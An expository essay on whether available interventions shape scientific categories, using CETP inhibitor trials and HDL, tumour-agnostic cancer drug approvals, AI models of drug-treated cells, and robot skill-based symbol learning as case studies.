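The protein CETP moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL and similar particles. According to *Unravelling HDL*, people with gene variants that weaken CETP tend to have more HDL, less LDL and less cardiovascular disease. Companies therefore developed drugs to block the protein, beginning with torcetrapib.

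In the main torcetrapib trial, 15,067 high-risk patients took a standard cholesterol-lowering drug, either alone or with torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 72 per cent and LDL had fallen by 25 per cent in the torcetrapib group, both of which should have helped. But *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* (Brody, Sitlani and colleagues, 2025) reports that this group had 25 per cent more cardiovascular events and 58 per cent more deaths than the group on the standard drug alone, and that the investigators stopped the trial early. The figure for deaths is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 14 to 119 per cent. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* gives the absolute increases as 1.2 percentage points for cardiovascular events and 0.4 points for deaths. Daniel Rader, senior author of the first published paper on the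 drug, told the JCI, a medical journal, that he had not anticipated these increases.

Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 millimetres of mercury. *Structure-based mechanism and inhibition of cholesteryl ester transfer protein* reports that the drug increased the production of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. The drug has the same effect in rats, which have no CETP, so the rise in blood pressure did not come from blocking CETP. Genetic analyses of CETP alone don't reproduce the drug's harms. Brody and colleagues instead started with 200 blood proteins whose levels changed in patients on torcetrapib. They used genetic data to estimate the lifetime effects of such changes, and found four proteins that probably helped to raise blood pressure.

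Because of these side effects, the trial could not settle whether HDL protects, and the later CETP drugs are better evidence on that question. *High-Density Lipoprotein*, a 2014 article, argues that the side effects were too small to explain the failure. It calculates that they would have had to raise deaths by about 125 per cent to cancel the expected benefits and still leave the 25 per cent increase it attributes to the trial. But the trial found a 58 per cent increase in deaths, and the 25 per cent figure was the increase in cardiovascular events. The calculation also assumes that each 1 per cent improvement in cholesterol prevents 1 per cent of deaths.

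| Drug | HDL | LDL | Result of the main trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | Up 72% | Down 25% | 25% more cardiovascular events |
| Dalcetrapib | Up 31–40% | Little change | No benefit |
| Evacetrapib | More than doubled | Down by about a third | No benefit |
| Anacetrapib | About doubled | Down | 9% fewer major coronary events |

Dalcetrapib came closest to changing HDL alone. It left LDL almost unchanged, as *HDL, Atherosclerosis, and Emerging Therapies* reports, and did not reduce cardiovascular events. The result for evacetrapib is harder to explain, because that drug lowered LDL as well. Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues found in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* that 12.9 per cent of patients on the drug had a cardiovascular event within a median of 26 months, against 12.8 per cent on placebo. The trial may have been too short for lower LDL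 to make a difference.

The anacetrapib trial, REVEAL, followed about 30,000 patients for around four years and reported in 2017. The drug doubled HDL and lowered non-HDL cholesterol (total cholesterol minus HDL) by 0.44 millimoles per litre. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) uses a figure from trials of LDL-lowering treatment, in which each fall of 1 millimole per litre in non-HDL cholesterol multiplies the rate of cardiovascular disease by 0.82. By that figure, a fall of 0.44 should prevent about 8 per cent of events. REVEAL found a 9 per cent reduction in major coronary events, so doubling HDL seems to have had little or no further benefit.

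Genetic evidence supports the same conclusion. Variants in the CETP gene change both HDL and LDL, so, as with the drugs, their effects can't be attributed to either one alone. But geneticists have studied a rare variant of the gene for another protein, endothelial lipase, that raises HDL without changing LDL. Carriers had no fewer heart attacks than other people, though they would have had about 13 per cent fewer if HDL were as protective as population surveys suggested.

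The standard example of ambiguous manipulation is probably wrong about HDL. People with low HDL have more heart disease, which makes HDL useful for prediction, but raising it doesn't seem to lower the risk. Even if HDL has no effect, diets A, B and C change the risk by −3, 0 and −2 points, so the effect of changing total cholesterol is still ambiguous. HDL cholesterol could be ambiguous too, since it measures how much cholesterol the HDL particles carry and not how well they work. Torcetrapib may have produced particles that worked badly, in which case another way of raising HDL might still help.

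### What replaced total cholesterol

Medicine now concentrates on the particles that carry cholesterol into artery walls. Each contains one molecule of a protein called apolipoprotein B, or apoB, so a blood test for apoB counts the particles. A drug can lower LDL cholesterol by removing particles or by leaving less cholesterol in each one, so LDL cholesterol is ambiguous too. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* describes an early study of torcetrapib in which LDL cholesterol fell by up to 42 per cent but apoB by only 26 per cent. Genetic studies suggest that the risk depends mainly on the number of particles, which may partly explain why evacetrapib disappointed.

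Even so, LDL cholesterol has remained a useful variable as researchers have found new ways to change it. Statins reduce the liver's production of cholesterol, ezetimibe reduces absorption from the gut, and injected antibodies such as evolocumab help the liver clear LDL from the blood. All three lower cardiovascular risk by roughly similar amounts for the same fall in LDL. In the VESALIUS-CV trial, reported in November 2025, evolocumab reduced coronary deaths, heart attacks and strokes by about a quarter among high-risk people who had never had a heart attack or stroke. Researchers now judge CETP drugs by their effect on LDL too, a change of purpose that *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* had raised as a question in its subtitle. The BROADWAY trial of the newest, obicetrapib, used LDL cholesterol as its main measure and in 2025 reported a fall of about a third compared with placebo.

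*Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) treats cholesterol as a pair of numbers, one for LDL and one for HDL. The pair splits the older variable, total cholesterol, because each pair of values adds up to a single total. If doctors keep only LDL, the new variable cuts across the old one instead. For example, if we count only LDL and HDL, two patients with a total of 200 may have LDL levels of 120 and 150, while two patients with an LDL level of 120 may have totals of 170 and 200.

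This case is consistent with the proof about nested repertoires because total cholesterol never captured every difference relevant to the old actions. The conflicting diet experiments showed this. Doctors used total cholesterol because laboratories could measure it easily.

The history gives the repertoire hypothesis only partial support. Researchers were separating LDL from HDL with centrifuges by about 1950, and by the late 1970s large surveys had linked LDL to a higher risk of heart disease and HDL to a lower one, decades before anyone tested a CETP drug. Researchers therefore divided the variable through new instruments and observation, then learned which part was worth changing once they could change each one.

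### Do causes depend on what agents can do?

Someone who still believes that HDL protects against heart disease could object that giving patients torcetrapib did not test this. In an influential definition by the philosopher James Woodward, an intervention on X to test its effect on Y must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. Torcetrapib fails this condition because it also raised blood pressure, which can contribute to heart disease independently of HDL.

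The objection is reasonable here but could become an excuse for any failed prediction. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) illustrate this in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* with two invented researchers. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she asks Omar to set B to 5 and predicts that A will not change. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A changes. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. When he tries something else and A stays the same, she takes it as confirmation. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if interventions are classified this way, any causal model that fits the passive data also passes every experiment. They consider the problem timely partly because large language models now propose experiments for human scientists to carry out.

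Doctors can avoid Sofia's mistake because their evidence of torcetrapib's side effects doesn't depend on any view about HDL. They measured the patients' blood pressure directly, and the rat experiments showed that the drug acts on something other than CETP. Dalcetrapib, which did not raise blood pressure, brought no benefit either.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose to avoid the circle by taking a set of elementary actions as given and using it to define cause and effect. They call this approach *phenomenological causality*. X causes Y if each elementary action either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X unchanged and changes the relation.

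In their model of two averages, X1 drives Y1 and Y2 drives X2, so under this definition the cause depends on which variables an agent can change. X̄ is the cause for an agent who can change only X1 and Y1, because changing X1 preserves the difference between the averages, while changing Y1 moves only Ȳ. Ȳ is the cause for an agent who can change only X2 and Y2.

In another of their examples, a player with an urn of red and blue balls can exchange a ball of either color for one of the other, and can add or remove a red ball. Exchanges keep the total constant, and adding or removing a red ball doesn't change the number of blue balls, so the number of blue balls causes the number of red ones. If the player could add and remove blue balls instead of red ones, the direction would reverse. Janzing and Garrido Mejia acknowledge that this may seem surprising. If the exchanges stood for a chemical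 reaction that turned red molecules into blue ones, then under the original rules the product would count as the cause and the raw material as the effect.

Philosophers had already disputed whether causation itself depends on agents in this way. Peter Menzies and Huw Price argued in 1993 that one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. They compared causation to colour, which many philosophers explain by how things look to normal observers. They answered the objection that "bringing about" is already a causal notion by arguing that people know this notion directly from their own experience of acting.

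Woodward agrees that causal claims are about what would happen under interventions, but his definition of an intervention doesn't mention agents. A natural event can count as an intervention, and facts about interventions hold whether or not anyone can perform them. The difference matters for events beyond human control, such as earthquakes caused by friction between continental plates. Menzies and Price answered that such cases resemble others that people can manipulate. Woodward objected that one must already know something about causes to know which resemblances matter. A laboratory model of an earthquake is informative only if the same causes operate in the model and in the real earthquake.

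D'Acunto and Battiloro (2025) are closer to Menzies and Price. In *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*, they hold that every causal model belongs to some subject's perspective and that it makes no sense to ask for the one true causal description of a system. Spirtes is closer to Woodward. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, he writes that a prediction about a manipulation holds even if the manipulation happens by accident, because there is "nothing magical about actions taken by people".

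Yet Spirtes also thinks that the actions people naturally take may not match the variables they use. He would not be surprised by a drug that changed total cholesterol but not the difference between LDL and HDL. Suppose a doctor had that drug and another that changed only the difference. The doctor could still produce any combination of LDL and HDL, but changing LDL alone would require both drugs. This doctor would find the total and the difference more convenient variables than LDL and HDL.

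On Woodward's view, the two agents in the model of averages don't disagree about any fact. One has learned what happens when X1 changes, and the other what happens when Y2 changes. Neither has learned the effect of "changing X̄", because X̄ has no single effect. Woodward's account seems better, since it also predicts what a third agent, able to change all four quantities, would find. The agency theory still describes something real, since each of the first two agents would find the two averages adequate for its own purposes.

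The repertoire hypothesis is about which variables agents find useful, so it doesn't require the stronger claim that causation depends on agents. LDL damaged arteries long before anyone had a drug to lower it. A doctor limited to diets like diet C and a doctor with the LDL pill could agree fully about what LDL does, but only the second would need to measure LDL separately.

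## Cancers grouped by organ and by mutation

Doctors usually name a cancer after the organ where it began, such as the lung, the breast or the colon. Since 2017, however, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved several drugs for any solid tumour with a particular molecular fault, wherever it began. A doctor may now treat a lung tumour and a salivary-gland tumour with the same drug, and two lung tumours with different drugs. The new categories therefore cut across the old ones, whereas LDL and HDL divided total cholesterol into parts. But the organ can still affect how well a drug aimed at a mutation works. A drug that blocks the BRAF V600E mutation works in about half of patients with melanoma, a skin cancer, and in very few with colorectal cancer.

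### Treatments that act on a place

Until the middle of the twentieth century, the main treatments for cancer were surgery and radiation. A surgeon needs to know where the tumour is, how far it has grown and what lies next to it. A radiotherapist also needs to know the tumour's location, because the safe dose depends on how much radiation the neighbouring organs can tolerate. A brain tumour and a colon tumour need entirely different operations even if they share a mutation, and colon tumours in similar positions need much the same operation whatever their mutations. The mutation therefore makes little difference to what an agent should do if it can only cut and irradiate.

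The staging system that the French surgeon Pierre Denoix developed in the 1940s follows the same logic. It records the size and local extent of the tumour, whether cancer has reached nearby lymph nodes and whether it has spread to distant organs. These factors roughly determine whether an operation could remove all of the cancer. Leukaemia, which no surgeon can cut out, doesn't fit this system, and doctors classify it by type of blood cell.

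Surgery can't be the whole explanation, because Giovanni Battista Morgagni used autopsies to trace diseases to particular organs in 1761, long before anaesthesia made most internal operations possible. Another reason is that organs were what people could see.

Doctors name a cancer after the organ where it began, even if it has spread. Breast cancer that has spread to the liver is still breast cancer, although a surgeon would have to operate on the liver to remove the tumour there. Its cells keep many properties of breast tissue, and these affect which drugs work. The organ in a cancer's name therefore indicates a type of cell as well as a location.

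### Drugs that act on a molecule

TRK proteins help nerve cells respond to growth signals, and adults make them mainly in the nervous system. Sometimes a chromosome breaks and rejoins so that part of a TRK gene fuses with another gene. The cell then makes a hybrid protein that is permanently switched on and drives the cell to multiply. These fusions may occur in up to 1 per cent of solid tumours, in many organs. The drug larotrectinib blocks all three TRK proteins.

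*Efficacy of Larotrectinib in TRK Fusion–Positive Cancers in Adults and Children* (Drilon, Laetsch and colleagues, 2018) reports on 55 patients aged 4 months to 76 years who were given the drug. They had 17 different cancer diagnoses, but all had tested positive for a TRK fusion. Independent radiologists found that 75 per cent responded (95 per cent confidence interval 61 to 85 per cent), which generally meant that their tumours had shrunk by at least 30 per cent. Seven patients had no detectable cancer left, and 71 per cent of responders were still benefiting a year after their response began. The study had no control group, but advanced tumours rarely shrink by this much without treatment.

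Drilon and colleagues conclude that the drug works regardless of tumour type. The breakdown by cancer in the drug's original US label makes this less certain. All 7 infantile fibrosarcomas and all 5 thyroid tumours responded, as did 10 of 12 salivary-gland tumours. Only 1 of 4 colon tumours responded, and none of the 5 tumours of the bile duct, appendix, breast or pancreas did. These groups are too small to rule out large differences between organs.

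Some of these failures may have been testing errors. Tumours grew despite treatment in six patients, one of whom already had a resistance mutation from an earlier TRK drug. Drilon and colleagues could retest tissue from three of the other five, and detected no fusion protein in any of them. Where real fusions are rare, as in colon cancer, a larger share of positive tests will be false, which could make cancers of that organ look resistant when they aren't. *Tissue-agnostic biomarkers in solid tumors* lists a later analysis of 180 patients with a response rate of 57 per cent. A different mix of patients may explain part of the drop.

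Many tumours that respond to treatment later become resistant. In all nine patients whom doctors retested after resistance developed, the TRK part of the fusion had acquired a new mutation, so the category "TRK fusion" needed dividing. Repotrectinib, a newer drug, makes the division less important because it produced responses in 58 per cent of patients who had never had a TRK drug and in 50 per cent of those who had. A doctor who always prescribed repotrectinib would have less reason to ask about earlier treatment, which shows how a stronger tool can reduce the need for a distinction.

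On 23 May 2017, a year before it approved larotrectinib, the FDA approved pembrolizumab for mismatch-repair-deficient solid tumours anywhere in the body. Citeline's *Biomarker Is King In Latest US FDA Cancer Drug Approval* reported that the agency had never before approved a cancer drug without specifying where the tumour was. Healthy cells use *mismatch repair* to correct most of the errors they make when copying DNA. Tumours that have lost it accumulate mutations and make abnormal proteins, which the immune system can recognise as foreign. Pembrolizumab helps the immune system attack these tumours by blocking PD-1, a protein that restrains immune cells.

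The evidence came from 149 patients in five trials without control groups, and about 40 per cent of the patients responded. *Evaluating Tissue-Agnostic Approvals in Thoracic and Head and Neck Malignancies* counts 15 tumour types in these data. But 90 of the patients had colorectal cancer, so the other types averaged about four patients each. The approval also covered organs from which the trials had no patients, so the FDA relied partly on its understanding of how the drug works.

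The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) lists nine drugs in *Drugs Approved to Treat Solid Tumors Anywhere in the Body*. Counting each pairing of a treatment with a molecular feature as one approval also gives nine, because pembrolizumab has two approvals, while dabrafenib and trametinib, which doctors give together, share one. Other counts differ slightly, and *Recent Therapeutic Improvements in Pediatric Oncology*, from October 2026, gives eight.

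| Molecular feature | Treatments approved for solid tumours in any organ |
|---|---|
| Mismatch-repair deficiency | Pembrolizumab; dostarlimab |
| High number of mutations | Pembrolizumab |
| TRK fusion | Larotrectinib; entrectinib; repotrectinib |
| RET fusion | Selpercatinib |
| BRAF V600E mutation | Dabrafenib with trametinib (not for colorectal cancer) |
| High level of the protein HER2 | Trastuzumab deruxtecan |

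One of these categories is tumours with a "high" number of mutations, and people set its threshold to decide who should get a drug. Ryan (2026), in *FDA Grants Full Approval to Pembrolizumab for Unresectable/Metastatic TMB-H Solid Tumors*, reports that the FDA raised the threshold from 10 to 13 mutations per million DNA letters. A tumour with 11 was in the category until October 2026 and is now outside it, although nothing about the tumour has changed.

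Doctors gained these drugs and kept surgery, so their new repertoire contains the old one. The proof about nested repertoires therefore implies that a hospital using every treatment will split its organ categories. Hospitals do this with "lung cancer with a TRK fusion", which lies wholly inside "lung cancer". The categories cut across organs when someone considers only the drug. A company that made larotrectinib and never operated on anyone could sort tumours by whether they have the fusion and ignore organs, unless the poor results in colon cancer turned out to be real.

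### The same mutation in skin and bowel

BRAF is one of a chain of proteins that carry growth signals from a cell's surface to its nucleus. The V600E mutation changes one building block of BRAF, at position 600, and leaves the protein permanently on. According to *Agnostic Administration of Targeted Anticancer Drugs*, about half of skin melanomas have the mutation, as do 5 to 10 per cent of colorectal cancers. Vemurafenib blocks the mutated protein. In a mid-stage trial in melanoma patients, described in *BRAF Mutation in Colorectal Cancers*, 53 per cent responded to the drug. The FDA approved it for melanoma in 2011.

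Kopetz, Desai and colleagues (2015), in *Phase II Pilot Study of Vemurafenib*, gave the drug to 21 patients whose colorectal cancer had the same mutation. One patient responded (5 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1 to 24 per cent). Seven others had stable disease for at least eight weeks, but the median time before the cancer progressed or the patient died was only 2.1 months. If the true response rate had been 53 per cent, as in melanoma, the chance of at most one response among 21 patients would have been about three in a million. The colorectal patients had similar amounts of the drug in their blood to melanoma patients, so poor absorption does not explain the low response rate.

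A later trial tested vemurafenib in many types of cancer that shared the mutation. *Targeting BRAF and RAS in Colorectal Cancer* reports that 42 per cent of patients with the most common form of lung cancer responded, but the drug again showed no activity in colorectal cancer.

| Cancer with a BRAF V600 mutation | Response to vemurafenib alone |
|---|---|
| Melanoma | 53% |
| Non-small-cell lung cancer | 42% |
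| Colorectal cancer | 5% |

*Unresponsiveness of colon cancer to BRAF(V600E) inhibition through feedback activation of EGFR* (2012) describes an experiment to find out why. Researchers silenced other signalling genes one at a time in colon cancer cells treated with vemurafenib. Silencing EGFR, a receptor on the cell surface that receives growth signals, made the drug much more effective. This experiment and later ones suggest the following sequence.

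1. Vemurafenib blocks the mutated BRAF, and the growth signal further down the chain falls.
2. That signal had also been holding EGFR back, so EGFR now becomes more active.
3. EGFR switches on the part of the chain above BRAF, and a related protein, CRAF, carries the signal past the block.
4. Within about a day, the growth signal has recovered.

Melanoma cells have little EGFR, so the last three steps barely happen in them. When the researchers added EGFR to melanoma cells, those cells became resistant to the drug too.

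The last result suggests that the organ is a proxy for some molecular difference, and that a doctor who could measure that difference would no longer need to know the organ. So far, nobody has found a measurement that can replace it. Kopetz and colleagues found no relation between the amount of EGFR in a patient's tumour and the patient's response, perhaps because the amount before treatment poorly predicts what EGFR does afterwards. Blocking EGFR as well also restored less of the drug's effect than expected. Targeted Oncology's *basket study suggests new combination therapy in colorectal cancer* reports only one response among 27 colorectal patients who took vemurafenib with cetuximab, an antibody against EGFR, although tumours shrank to some extent in about half of them.

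A different BRAF drug, encorafenib, has worked better. In the BEACON trial, reported in 2019, about 20 per cent of colorectal patients responded to encorafenib with cetuximab, against 2 per cent on standard treatment. In February 2026 the FDA fully approved encorafenib with cetuximab and chemotherapy for colorectal cancer with the mutation. The feedback through EGFR is therefore part of the explanation, but probably not all of it.

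Regulators still have to consider the organ when they approve drugs that target a mutation. About 41 per cent of 131 patients with various cancers responded to dabrafenib and trametinib, which block BRAF and the next protein in the chain. The FDA approved the pair for all solid tumours with the BRAF V600E mutation except colorectal cancer. Sotorasib targets the KRAS G12C mutation. Lung cancer patients can take it alone, but the FDA's January 2025 approval for colorectal cancer requires an EGFR antibody alongside it.

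Drilon and colleagues remark that response to earlier drugs of this type generally depended on both the mutation and the type of tumour, which makes larotrectinib unusual. The approval figures fit this. *An analysis of FDA drug approvals for oncological hematological malignancies* counts 217 new cancer drugs that the FDA had approved since 1998, of which nine, or 4 per cent, had an approval that covers tumours in any organ. The FDA's *Oncology (Cancer)/Hematologic Malignancies Approval Notifications* list no new treatment of this kind between November 2024 and August 2026. In that time the agency approved zenocutuzumab, which treats tumours with a fusion of the NRG1 gene, one organ at a time, starting with lung and pancreatic cancer in 2024 and adding bile-duct cancer in 2026.

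In August 2026 the FDA also approved daraxonrasib, which blocks the RAS family of proteins, for metastatic pancreatic cancer. The notice mentions no mutation, but more than nine in ten such cancers have a RAS mutation, so knowing the organ is nearly as informative as a genetic test. *Understanding the Promise and Challenges of Tumor-Agnostic Therapy*, from May 2026, recommends building tissue-specific factors into future drug development. The BRAF results are a good reason to do so, since a doctor choosing a BRAF drug needs to know both the mutation and the organ.

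### Was it the sequencing?

The drugs arrived at about the same time as cheap DNA sequencing, so better observation may have changed the categories, and the drugs may only have relied on the new ones.

Molecular testing was necessary. If doctors had given larotrectinib to randomly chosen cancer patients, at most 1 in 100 would have had the fusion, and three-quarters of those would have responded. The drug would have helped fewer than 1 patient in 100 and looked useless. Laboratories identified 50 of the trial's 55 patients by sequencing and the other five by an older method that uses fluorescent probes to mark particular genes.

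Yet researchers knew about the fusions long before doctors could use them to choose a treatment. They found the first in a colon tumour in the 1980s, and by 2002 they had also reported them in thyroid and breast cancers. Around 2000, pathologists were using one of the fusions to distinguish infantile fibrosarcoma from other childhood tumours that look similar under a microscope. This divided an existing category, whereas larotrectinib later gave doctors a reason to group infantile fibrosarcoma with some thyroid and lung tumours.

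However, observation alone had already begun to connect cancers of different organs. In 2010 pathologists described a salivary-gland cancer that resembled a rare breast cancer and carried the same gene fusion, so they named it "mammary analogue". Similarly, according to *BRAF Mutation in Colorectal Cancers*, doctors used BRAF V600E to predict how a patient's disease would develop until the melanoma drug made the mutation a treatment target. The mutation was useful to know about before anyone could act on it, as the convergence hypothesis would suggest.

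A better test is to see which groups appear when researchers have plenty of measurements and no particular treatment in mind. In 2018 Katherine Hoadley and colleagues used gene activity, chromosome changes and other molecular data to sort about 10,000 tumours of 33 types into 28 groups. Most of the groups matched the old categories, based on the tissue or cell type where the cancer began, though some categories were merged and others divided. One group, for example, combined squamous cancers, which arise from flat lining cells, from several organs. The 1 per cent of tumours with a TRK fusion did not form a separate group.

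TP53 is the most commonly mutated gene in cancer, and sequencing often finds its mutations in tumours of nearly every organ. Yet by August 2026 the FDA had approved no drug aimed at the mutant protein, and doctors do not treat "TP53-mutant solid tumours" as a single disease. This suggests that sequencing alone is not enough to create a treatment category, since TP53-mutant tumours should otherwise have been one of the first.

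The order in which the FDA approves cancer drugs and their matching tests reflects regulation more than the order of discovery. For eight of the nine drugs approved for cancers in any organ, the agency approved the matching test after the drug, and the average delay across all nine was 707 days. But laboratories had already used such tests to choose patients for the trials.

The effects of sequencing and drugs are also hard to separate because companies choose their targets from what biologists have already observed. The history is most consistent with observation supplying far more ways of grouping tumours than doctors could use, and drugs determining which became categories for treatment.

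### Models trained on treated cells

AI systems can now learn from many more interventions than any doctor will ever try on patients. In 2025 the company Tahoe Therapeutics released Tahoe-100M, a collection of measurements from 100 million cancer cells. Its researchers mixed 50 cancer cell lines (populations of tumour cells that laboratories keep growing) and exposed the mixture to about 1,100 combinations of drug and dose. They measured gene activity in each cell and used inherited DNA differences to identify its line. Because the lines were mixed, each drug reached all of them under the same conditions.

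The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used these and other data to train a model called State, also released in 2025. One part of State learned from nearly 170 million untreated cells, and the other from more than 100 million cells, from 70 cell lines, that researchers had exposed to drugs or altered genetically. Given a set of untreated cells and the name of a treatment, State predicts the gene activity that would follow. Arc's main tests measured how well State predicted which genes' activity would change, and how well its predictions distinguished one treatment from another. They didn't measure whether the cells that State represents as similar share an organ, a mutation or a feature that has no name yet.

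Researchers could test the repertoire hypothesis directly with data of this kind. They could group the 50 lines twice, once by gene activity before treatment and once by response to all the drugs, and compare both groupings with the lines' organs and mutations. If the hypothesis is right, the second grouping will follow organs less closely and drug targets more closely than the first. They could then remove every drug that acts on BRAF or its neighbours in the chain and train the model again. If BRAF-mutant lines still formed a separate group, the available interventions would matter less than the hypothesis implies.

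Experiments that disable one gene at a time suggest that disabling some genes separates cancers by tissue, while disabling others separates them by mutation. The Cancer Dependency Map project has run such experiments in more than a thousand cell lines. Melanoma lines tend to need SOX10, a gene important to pigment cells, while most other lines do not. Lines with KRAS mutations tend to need KRAS, whether they come from the pancreas, the lung or the colon.

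Experiments on cells in a dish can also give misleading results. Kopetz and colleagues note that experiments on colorectal cell lines had suggested vemurafenib would work, which was partly why it was tried in patients. A model trained on those experiments might have placed colorectal cancer too close to melanoma. Such data also leave out surgery and radiation aimed at part of the body. A model could learn from the data that a cell came from the colon, because tissue of origin affects how a cell responds to drugs, but it could not learn whether the tumour had grown into a blood vessel that a surgeon would have to avoid.

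## Robots and learning systems whose actions were chosen by researchers

Researchers can choose a robot's actions and inspect the categories it forms, whereas nobody can take away half of a hospital's drugs to see whether its doctors begin to group tumours differently. In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) worked out which categories a robot needs to plan with a given list of actions. Their theorem is probably the most direct formal support for the repertoire hypothesis, but it is about planning, and a robot may need a distinction for other purposes.

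### A lock, a key and four facts

In the opening example, a robot must fetch a key and open a lock in a small grid, a much larger grid, and a real room with a real robot. Planning one small movement at a time gets harder with each version. The robot then receives skills for going to the key, going to the lock, picking up the key when close enough, and opening the lock when next to it and holding the key. With these skills, the three versions become the same planning problem, which requires only four yes-or-no facts: whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open. Exact positions and joint angles still matter for carrying out each skill, but the planner can ignore them.

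Each skill has a *start set*, the states from which the robot can run it, and an *effect set*, the states in which it may leave the robot. A *symbol* is a name for a set of states, such as all those in which the robot is holding the key. The robot can use these sets to check whether a plan is certain to run to the end.

1. Take Z0, the set of states the robot might be in now, and check that all of it lies inside the start set of the first skill.
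2. Work out Z1, the set of all states that the first skill could lead to from Z0.
3. Check that Z1 lies inside the start set of the second skill, and continue in the same way to the last skill.

If I1, I2, …, In are the start sets, the plan is feasible exactly when

Z0 ⊆ I1, Z1 ⊆ I2, …, Zn−1 ⊆ In,

where ⊆ means "lies wholly inside". The goal counts as a final skill that can run only in goal states.

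Suppose the robot starts somewhere in the room and isn't holding the key. The plan "go to the key, pick it up, go to the lock, open it" passes the test. Going to the key always leaves the robot close enough to pick it up. Going to the lock changes the robot's position but not its grip, so it arrives still holding the key and can open the lock. If the plan leaves out picking up the key, the robot arrives without it, and that state is outside the start set for opening the lock.

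Konidaris and colleagues prove that a robot can judge any plan if it has symbols for the start set of every skill and can work out, in symbols, where each skill may lead. They also argue that these abilities are necessary, because any other correct test must impose the same conditions. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2014), in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, had already noted a limit to the claim of necessity. If every skill in a world sets a row of switches showing which skills can run next, a robot could read the switches and ignore everything else. The claim therefore means only that, for any other test, somebody could construct a world in which it gives a wrong answer. The 2014 paper still concludes that the environment and the actions "completely determine" the symbols that planning requires, which seems too strong for a robot that only has to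 work in one convenient world.

### Adding and removing a skill

The lock-and-key example shows what happens when the list of skills changes. Suppose the robot starts without the key and its goal is to open the lock, unless the table gives another goal. A symbol disappears once no plan depends on it.

| Change to the skills | What happens to the symbols |
|---|---|
| Remove "open the lock"; the goal is now to hold the key | "Next to the lock" and "lock open" disappear |
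| Remove "pick up the key" | All four disappear |
| Add "push the door open", which requires an open lock; the goal is now an open door | "Door open" appears |
| Add "hand the key to a person", which requires holding it by the blade | "Holding the key" splits into "by the blade" and "by the head" |

Removing "pick up the key" has the largest effect. Being near the key mattered only for picking it up. Without that skill, the robot never holds the key and can never open the lock, so standing next to the lock is no better than standing anywhere else. If the robot sometimes started with the key in its gripper, only "near the key" would disappear.

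The proof about nested repertoires would predict the split in the last row, since both new symbols lie inside the old one. The key and the robot's sensors have not changed, but the robot now has a use for the difference between the two grips.

Replacing skills can have a different result. Konidaris and colleagues draw one robot in one room with two alternative sets of skills. With one set, the robot drives to the middle of a wall, so it needs symbols such as "at the left wall". With the other, it follows a wall until it reaches a corner or a door, so it needs symbols such as "in the lower left corner". The two vocabularies pick out different places, and neither subdivides the other. A robot with both sets of skills would need both vocabularies. This is the comparison needed to test the repertoire hypothesis, but it is a drawing and did not require training the two robots.

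### Numbers that change together

A robot's low-level state is a long list of numbers, such as positions, angles and light levels. Konidaris and colleagues group these into *factors*. Two numbers belong to the same factor if exactly the same skills change them.

In their example, the state has seven numbers and the robot has three skills. Skill A changes numbers 1, 2 and 3, skill B changes 3, 4 and 5, and skill C changes 5, 6 and 7. Numbers 1 and 2 form one factor because only skill A changes them. Numbers 6 and 7 form another because only skill C changes them. Numbers 3, 4 and 5 are each a separate factor, for a total of five.

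If the robot loses skill C, numbers 4 and 5 merge into one factor, because only skill B now changes them. Numbers 6 and 7 become fixed features of the world. If the robot instead gains a skill that changes only number 1, numbers 1 and 2 separate. A new skill can split factors but never merge them, because two numbers that already respond to different skills will continue to do so.

Factors let a robot plan with less computation because a skill overwrites whole factors and leaves the others unchanged. They also explain why a robot might treat several of a physicist's variables as one thing. For a robot that only ever picks up a whole key, the key's horizontal and vertical positions are a single factor, the key's location.

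### A playroom, a computer game and a cupboard

Konidaris and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. The first was a simulated playroom in which a program controls an eye, a hand and a marker among five objects: a light switch, a bell, a ball and two buttons. There is also a toy monkey, which cries out if the bell rings while the light is off and the music is on. The program can press the music button only when the light is on, so to make the monkey cry out it has to turn the light on, start the music, turn the light off and then throw the ball at the bell.

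The playroom is described by 33 low-level numbers and has 20 skills, but only six factors. One factor contained all ten distances between the hand and the objects, since moving the hand changes all of them. The eye and the marker each had a similar factor, and the music, the light and the monkey's cry had one each. Using the resulting 20 symbols, a standard planner took under three milliseconds to find the 13-step plan for making the monkey cry.

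For this test, the researchers wrote the start and effect sets by hand. When the program learned the sets from thousands of examples instead, small errors at the edges made the method fail. If the learned effect set of "move the hand to the button" extends even slightly beyond the learned start set of "press the button", the test rejects a plan that would have worked. The researchers therefore replaced the sets with probabilities, so that the planner multiplies the probabilities that each successive skill can be run.

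The second task was a computer game in which the player must find a key, open a door, collect treasure and return to the starting ladder. The program learned from 4,000 randomly chosen skills, such as climbing a ladder or jumping left. It grouped the game's nine low-level numbers into seven factors. The two coordinates of the key became one factor, as did those of the treasure. The player's coordinates stayed separate, presumably because walking changes one and climbing the other. The program could also represent unreliable skills, such as a jump onto a ledge that succeeded about 53 per cent of the time. It planned the whole task, a sequence of 42 skills and about 3,800 elementary moves, in less than a fifth of a second.

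For one start set, the program learned that the player could climb down the top ladder whenever it was high enough on the screen, almost regardless of its horizontal position. A person would instead say that the player must be at the top of the ladder. Both descriptions work because concrete blocks fill the rest of that level, so the player can never be there. If someone removed the blocks, the program's category would wrongly include positions away from the ladder.

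The third task used a physical robot with two arms, in a room with a cooler, a cupboard, a bottle and a light switch. The switch controlled a lamp inside the cupboard, bright enough to keep the robot from perceiving anything inside. The open cupboard door blocked the switch, and the robot could not open either container while holding the bottle. The researchers gave it ten skills and recorded 167 uses of them. From depth images, map positions and joint angles, the robot learned symbols that people would readily label "cupboard open", "switch up" or "at the cooler".

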